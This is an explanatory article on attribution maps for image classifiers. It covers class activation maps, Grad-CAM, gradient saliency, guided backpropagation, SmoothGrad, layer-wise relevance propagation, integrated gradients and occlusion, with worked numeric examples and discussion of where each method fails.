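# Class activation maps and attribution maps: how they localise concepts in neural networks, and where they fail

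## What does it mean to localise a concept in a neural network?

A class activation map is a heat map over a picture that marks the regions behind an image classifier's score for one class, such as "train" or "duck". It is one kind of attribution map, a heat map that gives each pixel or region of the input a share of responsibility for an output. Researchers developed these maps for convolutional neural networks, the standard tool of image recognition through the 2010s. People usually train these networks on pictures labelled with what they show but not where it is. The network still computes its answer from pixels, some of which must matter more than others, and researchers use the maps to try to find out which ones.

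Localising a concept can mean finding either the places in an image where the network's internal values respond to that concept or the places that affected the network's output. A reader who confuses the two will misread a heat map even when the map is accurate.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three cells wide and three high. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds the products and normally sets a negative sum to zero. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers called a feature map (many papers say "activation map"). A layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of feature maps, one per channel, and the next layer slides its own filters over that stack.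 The GoogLeNet variant built for *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced class activation maps, has 1,024 channels in its last convolutional layer, each with a feature map of 14 × 14 cells.

Pooling layers sit between the convolutions and shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value or the mean of each small block. As a result, a large patch of the input image can affect each cell in a late layer. This patch is the cell's receptive field. The code library *receptive field* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists a width of 483 pixels for the common network ResNet-50 and 1,027 for the deeper ResNet-101. Both networks usually take images only 224 pixels wide, so any cell in the last grid can in principle depend on any pixel. In practice, the influence is much more concentrated. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found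 in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. It is therefore reasonable, though only approximate, to treat a cell as describing the patch of image behind it.

At the end the network has to turn its feature maps into one number per class, the class score. In the design that Zhou and colleagues used, global average pooling first replaces each feature map $k$ by its mean value $F_k$. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of those means,

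$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where training has set the weight $w_k^c$ that channel $k$ carries for class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. A probability can rise merely because the scores of rival classes fell, which is one reason to build a map from the class score instead.

Many of the maps also need the gradient of the class score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a gradient as the response of the prediction to an infinitesimal change in the input. If the gradient for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel and for every cell of every feature map. This estimate holds only for small changes, so it may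 not predict the effect of painting over the pixel altogether.

### Where position survives and where it disappears

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position and puts each result in the corresponding cell of a new grid. If a train in the picture moves left, the pattern of activations it causes moves left too. A feature map enlarged to the size of the picture therefore lines up with what the picture shows.

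Older classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers. These networks flatten all the feature maps into one long list, and each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the entire list. Each entry still comes from a known cell, but a unit that sums the whole list doesn't correspond to any location in the picture, and neither does anything computed from it later. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) describes how these layers "throw away spatial coordinates". It also notes that a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolution whose filter covers its whole input. On a larger picture that filter can slide, producing a coarse grid of scores for each class instead of a single score.

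Global average pooling also discards position, but in a much simpler way. It gives every cell of a feature map equal weight in the mean, so we can divide the class score exactly into contributions from each position. Class activation maps are based on this division.

### Three meanings of "concept"

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, defines a semantic concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that a person could use to label an image or a patch of one. Semantic concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The definition does not specify what in the network should represent a concept, and researchers have settled on three different candidates.

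The most obvious way to define a concept is as an output class. "Train" is then whatever the train score measures, and a map for the concept is a map for that score. The network already computes the score, so nobody needs to collect more examples. However, this definition only covers concepts that are among the network's labels. Schwalbe gives the example of a pedestrian detector that has an output for the person but none for body parts, although an engineer checking its safety may well want to know whether it represents legs.

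Other researchers have treated a single channel as the concept. Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, and they called its feature map "the map of the presence of this visual pattern". Network Dissection, a 2017 method, matched individual channels with named concepts. This approach can locate concepts that the network has no output for. But it assumes that each concept has its own channel, which nothing in ordinary training enforces.

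The remaining candidate is a direction in activation space. At any one position, the values of the 1,024 channels in the example above define a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. A concept such as "striped" may correspond to high values in some channels, moderate values in others and low values in a few more. A vector that lists these proportions is called a concept vector, and how far the activations at a position extend along it indicates how much of the pattern is there. A single channel is the special case where only one entry of the vector is non-zero. Schwalbe traces this approach to two methods from 2018, Net2Vec and TCAV, which both learn the vector from examples that people have labelled.

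A "map of stripes" made from the best single channel may differ from one made from a concept vector, even when both come from the same layer and the same picture. Anyone who publishes such a map needs to say which kind it is.

### Presence and use

Localising a concept can mean finding where the network registers it (presence), which can be determined from the activations without reference to any class score. It can also mean finding which places changed the output (use), which makes sense only for a particular output. Schwalbe makes much the same distinction between two branches of research. Attribution methods look for the input regions behind a concrete decision, whereas concept analysis investigates whether and how well a layer represents a concept.

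The part of an image that a classifier uses to recognise an object can differ from the part the object occupies. For example, nearly every photograph of a train also shows tracks, and a label for the whole picture does not distinguish the two, so a classifier can get its training pictures right by responding to the tracks. If it responds only to the tracks, an accurate map of what it uses for its train score will highlight the tracks and not the locomotive. Someone who wanted a box around the train would consider this map a failure, but it correctly shows what the classifier relies on, and a map that covered the train would be misleading about that.

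*Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) presents a method for drawing boxes around objects that also separates rather well where an object is from what the network uses to recognise it. Kolesnikov and Lampert started with the regions that class activation maps had marked for a class. They represented each region by its activations in one convolutional layer and grouped these vectors into two to four clusters per class. For each cluster, they drew heat maps showing how closely each region of a picture resembled it. A person looked at about a dozen pictures and marked each cluster as the object or as a distractor, their word for something that merely tends to appear alongside the object. Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, 182 had at least one distractor cluster, such as water for speedboats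 or snow for snowmobiles.

The class maps highlighted the train and the tracks together, but the underlying activations formed separate clusters for each. The network therefore represented them differently, even though training on the image label did not require it to score them differently. Kolesnikov and Lampert also remark that their clusters are patterns across many channels, whereas earlier work looked for one filter per object part. That counts in favour of directions over single channels, although they did not set out to test this.

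Better mapping methods cannot remove this difficulty in general. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) argues this using the example of duck images. If a patch of water predicts the label "duck" better than a patch showing a duck's feet, any method that ranks patches by how well they predict the label will rank the water above the feet, even if it uses the exact probabilities. Fixing this requires different images (ducks with visible feet, water without ducks) or some information about where the ducks are.

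A network may also detect something clearly without using it to score the class in question. A map of presence for "person" might highlight the driver in the cab, even though the train score would be the same without him. To test whether the network uses something, we have to alter the image or the activations and measure the score again. The result still depends on the alteration because, as Wang and colleagues note, removing part of an image introduces noise that may also lower the score.

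### Why researchers wanted such maps

Localisation was appealing partly because drawing boxes around objects by hand is slow, and a classifier that could find objects from labels alone would save that work. Researchers also distrusted classifiers because networks are prone to shortcuts, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines as features that predict the label in training but not once conditions change. Accuracy on a test set does not expose a shortcut if the test pictures contain it too. A well-known example is the Chinese-character watermarks on many ImageNet pictures of the class "carton". According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a widely available VGG-16 network uses these watermarks to predict the class.

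In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network that could tell these two sources apart could therefore go a long way towards predicting pneumonia without using any evidence from the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images. They then made maps using the method of Zhou and colleagues, which on individual X-rays highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right.

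The maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they show that the token was available as a clue. They don't show that a pneumonia detector relied on it, though people often retell the story that way. The token was also one of many clues. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in the last grid could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left most of the evidence in place.

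The better evidence that pneumonia networks used the source of the image came from an experiment without maps. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which weren't used in training. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This established that networks use clues to an image's source when those clues help predict pneumonia. The map had suggested what one such clue might look like.

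The main methods for making maps and finding concepts appeared in roughly this order: gradient saliency maps and deconvolutional networks (2013), guided backpropagation (2014), layer-wise relevance propagation and class activation maps (2015), Grad-CAM (2016), integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Network Dissection (2017), Net2Vec and TCAV (2018), ACE (2019), concept bottleneck models and concept localisation maps (2020), and relevant subspaces (2022). Grad-CAM is still used, for example in *STARLINC* (2026), a system for removing satellite trails from images.

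## What do gradients traced back to the pixels show?

The most direct way to find which parts of a picture affected a class score is to calculate backwards from the score, layer by layer, to the pixels. This gives a value for every pixel, far more detail than a 14 × 14 grid can hold. In some methods that work this way, however, much of the detail comes from the picture itself and has little to do with the class.

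### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier so simple that it needs no special method. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as a list. The size of a pixel's weight is then a fair measure of how much that pixel matters. A convolutional network is not linear, but close to any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score:

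$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass from the class score gives each pixel of a colour image three gradients, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values as the pixel's brightness in the map.

The look of a gradient map depends partly on how it is plotted. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer pictures on ImageNet by dropping the sign of the gradients and plotting their absolute values. They suggested that this helps because a dark ball on a bright background can produce negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are balls. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard data set. They also capped the brightest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels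 can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Plain gradient maps tend to be brighter around the object, but they are speckled and hard to read. Most later methods are attempts to fix this, and the earliest changed one step of the backward pass.

### Three rules for a ReLU

That step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero: $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$.

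Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation in a feature map. Their method, deconvolution, keeps that activation, sets all others in the layer to zero and works back down to the pixels. At each pooling layer, it puts the value back where the maximum was, using positions ("switches") recorded during the forward pass. It then removes negative values with a ReLU and applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

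This is almost the same computation as the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that backpropagation also uses the flipped filters and sends its signal through the position of the maximum, so only the ReLU step differs. Let $y$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. The signal $T$ that continues downwards is

$$T = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R & \text{plain gradient} \\ \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R & \text{deconvolution} \\ \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R & \text{guided backpropagation} \end{cases}$$

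where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

| $y$ (forward) | $R$ (from above) | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Its network had no max-pooling, so deconvolution had no switches to use and failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. Adding the forward condition tied the result to the image again, and the new maps were very sharp with or without switches.

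Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce sharper maps, but neither can identify evidence against a class, as Wang and colleagues note. An active unit that lowered the score sends back a negative signal, and both methods delete it (second row of the table).

### Why the sharpest maps barely change with the class

Guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for "tabby cat" as for an unrelated class. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that it was the worst of the methods they compared at telling apart two objects in one picture, but they didn't explain why. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this happens because guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image.

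Their proof concerns a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. Given a large number of random filters, about half respond positively to any one patch of the image, and each of these contains a little of the patch's own pattern plus a random remainder. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that responded (the forward condition) and adds them up with positive weights only (the backward condition). The random remainders cancel out, leaving the patch's pattern. Repeating this over all patches rebuilds the image. The class affects the result only through the positive weights, whose average is the same for every class.

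The plain gradient selects the same filters, but its weights have both signs, so the patch's pattern cancels too and the map is random noise. Deconvolution has the positive weights but includes filters that didn't respond, so its map is noise too. With max-pooling, deconvolution also begins to reconstruct the image. The largest value in a block nearly always comes from a filter that responded, so the switches select roughly the same filters as the forward condition. The selection is imperfect, which may be why deconvolution maps have an odd texture.

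The effect depends on small filters. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels over three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for a close reconstruction. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit acts as a filter over the whole picture, and 70,000 of them gave a worse image than 64 convolutional filters.

The argument is only approximate for trained networks, because their filters respond to particular features, such as edges. Patches without edges drop out, so the reconstruction is partial. To explain why the class still makes no difference, Nie and colleagues compared the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found very similar histograms. They infer that the gradients of any two such units with respect to the image are almost the same. This inference is the weakest step, because two lists of weights can have the same histogram but have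 their large values in different places.

The experiments on the trained network make up for much of that. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two maps hardly changed.

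So a crisp outline of a cat in a guided backpropagation map is poor evidence that the network used that outline for its "cat" score. (Guided Grad-CAM, a later hybrid, multiplies the sharp map by a coarser one that does depend on the class.) The result only partly supports the plain gradient, because its maps also differed strongly between classes in a VGG-16 network with random weights, where they were pure noise. A map that changes with the class may still mark the wrong pixels. Randomisation tests examine a related question, whether maps depend on what a network has learned.

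### Where the speckle comes from

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that the speckle appears because the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they also considered that the speckle might be accurate and the network might really rely on pixels scattered across the picture. They gradually moved one image towards a copy with added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely.

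Theoretical work on training gives a reason to expect such instability. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at two different inputs. Suppose that in every layer half of the ReLUs are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. In a plain feedforward network with random initial weights, the correlation between the two gradients is then $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit and the output. At 24 layers, that is about one in 17 million. They also found that the gradient of a 24-layer network with a single number as input resembled white noise when plotted. In residual networks, whose skip connections let signals bypass layers, the correlation falls far more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the usual normalisation.

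This suggests why heat maps are speckled but doesn't prove it. The theorem describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also assumes that inputs share only a quarter of their active units, but two nearly identical pictures may share far more. Shattering can explain only noise, not why guided backpropagation gives the same map for every class, which results from the altered ReLU rule.

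If the gradient at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, and repeats this $n$ times:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map for class $c$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, so a map takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. They inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, and a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful.

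The added noise can also give pixels values that no real image could have, for example by making a nearly white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that almost every SmoothGrad map contains noise from such samples, with a proportion as high as 12.62%, and proposes adjusting the sampling to avoid this.

### From sensitivity to shares of the score

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed. In a linear model, input $x_i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, and the score is the sum of these products plus a constant. The counterpart for a network is the gradient times the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

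Maps of gradient times input look cleaner, but partly for bad reasons. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. Black pixels also always score zero if black has the value zero, so the map would never mark a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised it correctly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the score directly. It starts with the class score as the total "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it on the forward pass:

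$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, its activation times the connecting weight. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, a requirement that *What is relevant in a text document?*, an application of LRP to text, calls the conservation principle.

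The division produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, a unit with a relevance of 1 would pass down 30 and −29. The ε-rule makes the division more stable by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator. With a constant of 1, the value used in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, the two inputs receive about 2.7 and −2.6. These no longer add up to 1, so relevance is not exactly conserved. That study applied the ε-rule to the fully connected layers and a different rule to the convolutional ones. The resulting maps of tissue images show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

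Wang and colleagues report that LRP's ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if we ignore the stabilising constant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised a more basic objection to LRP in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They constructed two small networks that compute the same function, one subtracting 1 before a ReLU and the other after it, and LRP gave them different attributions. A map meant to explain what a network computes shouldn't depend on such details of how the network computes it.

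### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient doesn't have that fault, but it fails in another way. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

At $x = 0$ the output is $1 - 1 = 0$. It rises steadily until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so $f(2) = 1$. Raising the input from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and so is gradient times input, because the function has saturated. Something similar may happen with a photograph that contains plenty of evidence for a class, if a small change to any one piece of that evidence doesn't change the output.

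Integrated gradients deals with this by looking at the whole route to the input. We choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of anything to recognise, often a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual image $x$. We average the gradient along the way and multiply by the distance each pixel has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

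In the example, $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, so the path is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 afterwards. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$.

That equals $f(2) - f(0)$. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

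They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. But uniqueness is a reason to prefer the method only if one accepts the axioms. For example, for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

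### What the baseline costs

The attribution in the example was 1 because the baseline was 0. For the same network and input, it would be 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. An integrated gradients map explains the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so it depends on a baseline that someone has to choose.

No baseline is neutral for images. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero attribution to any pixel with the same value as the baseline, so a black baseline makes the black ball invisible again, and a white one would hide white objects. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but they add that this isn't sufficient. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions relative to that picture could include artefacts of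 the alteration. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and they acknowledge that random noise meets this requirement as well as a black image does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out more generally that every baseline implicitly assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing.

With a black baseline, the straight path runs through dimmed versions of the photograph, and the gradients there can add noise to the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaces the straight path with one that reveals the least important pixels first. In an example with a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot.

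### Occlusion

Gradients are a substitute for a simpler experiment, which is to cover part of the picture and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

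In their other examples, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to one part of the picture, while the class probability depended on another. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

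Occlusion needs no gradients or access to the network's internals. It also handles the saturation example, since replacing the 2 with a 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But it needs many forward passes. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 25 × 25 = 625 passes, and covering each pixel separately would take 50,176. A plain gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. The gap is a little smaller for someone who wants maps for many classes, because each forward pass produces every class score.

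A large square gives a blurred map, and a small one may cover too little to change the score. When several regions each contain enough evidence, as in the hospital X-rays, covering any one of them may barely change the score. Grey is itself a baseline, so the score may drop merely because the altered picture is unlike the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues caution.

### Which methods lasted

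Researchers have continued to develop integrated gradients and SmoothGrad more than the altered ReLU rules. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues put methods that integrate gradients in their own category and treat averaging over noisy copies as a final step that can improve almost any gradient map. Further work includes *AdaptGrad*, also from 2024, and *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, in which Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen generalise integrated gradients to produce fine-grained maps for image classifiers. Researchers have also applied LRP well beyond photographs. For example, *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* applies it to a network that assesses people's balance from how they walk.

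The plain gradient is now used mainly as a component of these methods. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution can still help show which pattern in an image activates a particular unit, which was their original purpose, but they are a poor choice for explaining why a network scored one class above another.

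## How do class activation maps and Grad-CAM work?

A class activation map shows how much each position in the last convolutional layer adds to the score for a given class. We compute it at that layer, where activations still have positions. The map has only as many cells as the layer, often 14 × 14, but each cell's value depends directly on the class. Guided backpropagation produces finely detailed maps, but they hardly change with the class.

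### Dividing the class score among positions

In the network design of Zhou and colleagues, the class score is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. Let $A_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in a feature map. If we write out each mean and then exchange the two sums, we get

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

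The inner sum on the right has a value at every position. This is the class activation map (CAM):

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

The class score is therefore the mean of the map. Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead, so their score is the sum of the map, but the constant factor $Z$ does not change which regions the map highlights. They also set the output layer's bias to zero, so every part of the score comes from a position in the map.

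A made-up layer with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells is enough to check this:

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = (1,\ 0.5).$$

Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The class activation map is

$$M = 1 \cdot A_1 + 0.5 \cdot A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

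and its mean is 6/4 = 1.5 again. The top-left cell accounts for two thirds of the score and each of the bottom cells for one sixth.

For another class, the network uses the same feature maps with different weights. If these are −0.5 and 1, the map has −2 in the top left and 2 in both bottom cells, and the score is 0.5. The pattern in the top left now lowers the class's score. Zhou and colleagues show how the map changes with the class in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

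This division is exact for the last layer, but it doesn't extend to earlier layers. A bright cell shows that the activations there raised the score, but it doesn't show which pixels in the cell's receptive field caused those activations.

### From a small grid to a box

We enlarge the map to the size of the input image so that we can lay one over the other. If the map is 14 × 14 and the image is 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the steps between blocks. This smoothing produces the rounded blobs of a typical class activation map, which contain no more detail than the original 196 numbers.

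Zhou and colleagues also used their maps to draw boxes around objects. They kept the parts of the map above 20% of its maximum, took the largest connected region and drew the smallest box that contained it. In the two-channel example, 20% of the maximum is 0.8, so three cells exceed the threshold and the box covers the whole grid. With a threshold of 30%, or 1.2, the box covers only the top-left cell. The network and the map are the same in both cases, so any localisation score based on such boxes partly measures the choice of threshold.

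### What CAM requires of the network

The derivation requires that only pooling and one linear layer come between the feature maps and the class score, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify the networks they studied. They removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, and the last convolutional layers from GoogLeNet to get a finer grid (14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7). They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, a pooling layer and a new output layer, and trained each network further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images.

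This made the networks somewhat less accurate. The share of validation images with a wrong top answer rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. For someone who wants to understand an existing classifier, the retraining may be a bigger problem than the lost accuracy, because the map then explains a different network.

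The type of pooling affects how much of an object the network learns to respond to. With max pooling, only the largest value in each feature map reaches the output, so training does little to encourage a response to the rest of an object once one part is recognisable. In the example, $A_2$ would contribute the same amount if only one of its two bottom cells were active. With average pooling, every additional active cell raises the score. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways and found little difference in classification error (35.0% with average pooling, 35.6% with max pooling), but average pooling gave somewhat better bounding boxes.

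The output weights can also come from a classifier trained later. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers for other data sets on the network's pooled values, then made maps from the new weights. For the action "brushing teeth", the map highlighted the toothbrush, although the network had learned only object classes. In principle, the same method works with a detector for any concept, which makes CAM similar to projection onto a concept vector.

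### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

VGG-16 in its original form has several fully connected layers after its last convolution, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, filled this gap with gradients. One backward pass from the class score (before the softmax) gives the gradient at every cell of the last convolutional layer's feature maps,

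$$g_k(x,y) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}.$$

The average of these gradients over a feature map becomes its weight. We then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} g_k(x,y), \qquad L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(x,y)\Big).$$

If the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, this gives the class activation map again. The class score is then $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$, so raising any cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount. The gradient is the same at every cell, its average is also $w_k^c/Z$, and the weighted sum is $M_c(x,y)/Z$. In the two-channel example, $Z$ is 4, the gradients are 0.25 throughout $A_1$ and 0.125 throughout $A_2$, and the Grad-CAM map is

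$$L = 0.25 \cdot A_1 + 0.125 \cdot A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix},$$

exactly a quarter of the class activation map. The main text of the paper leaves out the constant and equates the two sets of weights, while the appendix keeps it and points out that scaling the map for display removes it.

The ReLU can still change the map. For the class with weights −0.5 and 1, Grad-CAM sets the negative top-left cell to zero and leaves 0.5 in each of the bottom cells. These add up to 1, while the class score is 0.5, so the map no longer divides up the score. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without it their localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging recovers the discarded evidence, which in this example is 0.5 in the top left and zero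 elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues call such a map a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it marks should make the network more confident in the class.

### What the average leaves out

When fully connected layers follow the feature maps, the gradient varies from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM becomes an approximation. Like the gradient, it can misjudge the effect of large changes and miss features whose effect has saturated. It also gives each feature map a single weight, even though a fully connected layer may respond differently to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

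Suppose that in the two-channel example, the gradient for $A_1$ is 1 in the top-left cell and −1 in the other three. The pattern is present only in the top left, where it raises the score. The average gradient is −0.5, however, so Grad-CAM multiplies the 4 in that cell by −0.5 and the ReLU then deletes it. The most important evidence in the picture has disappeared because of gradients at places where the feature map was empty. (HiResCAM, a later method, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.)

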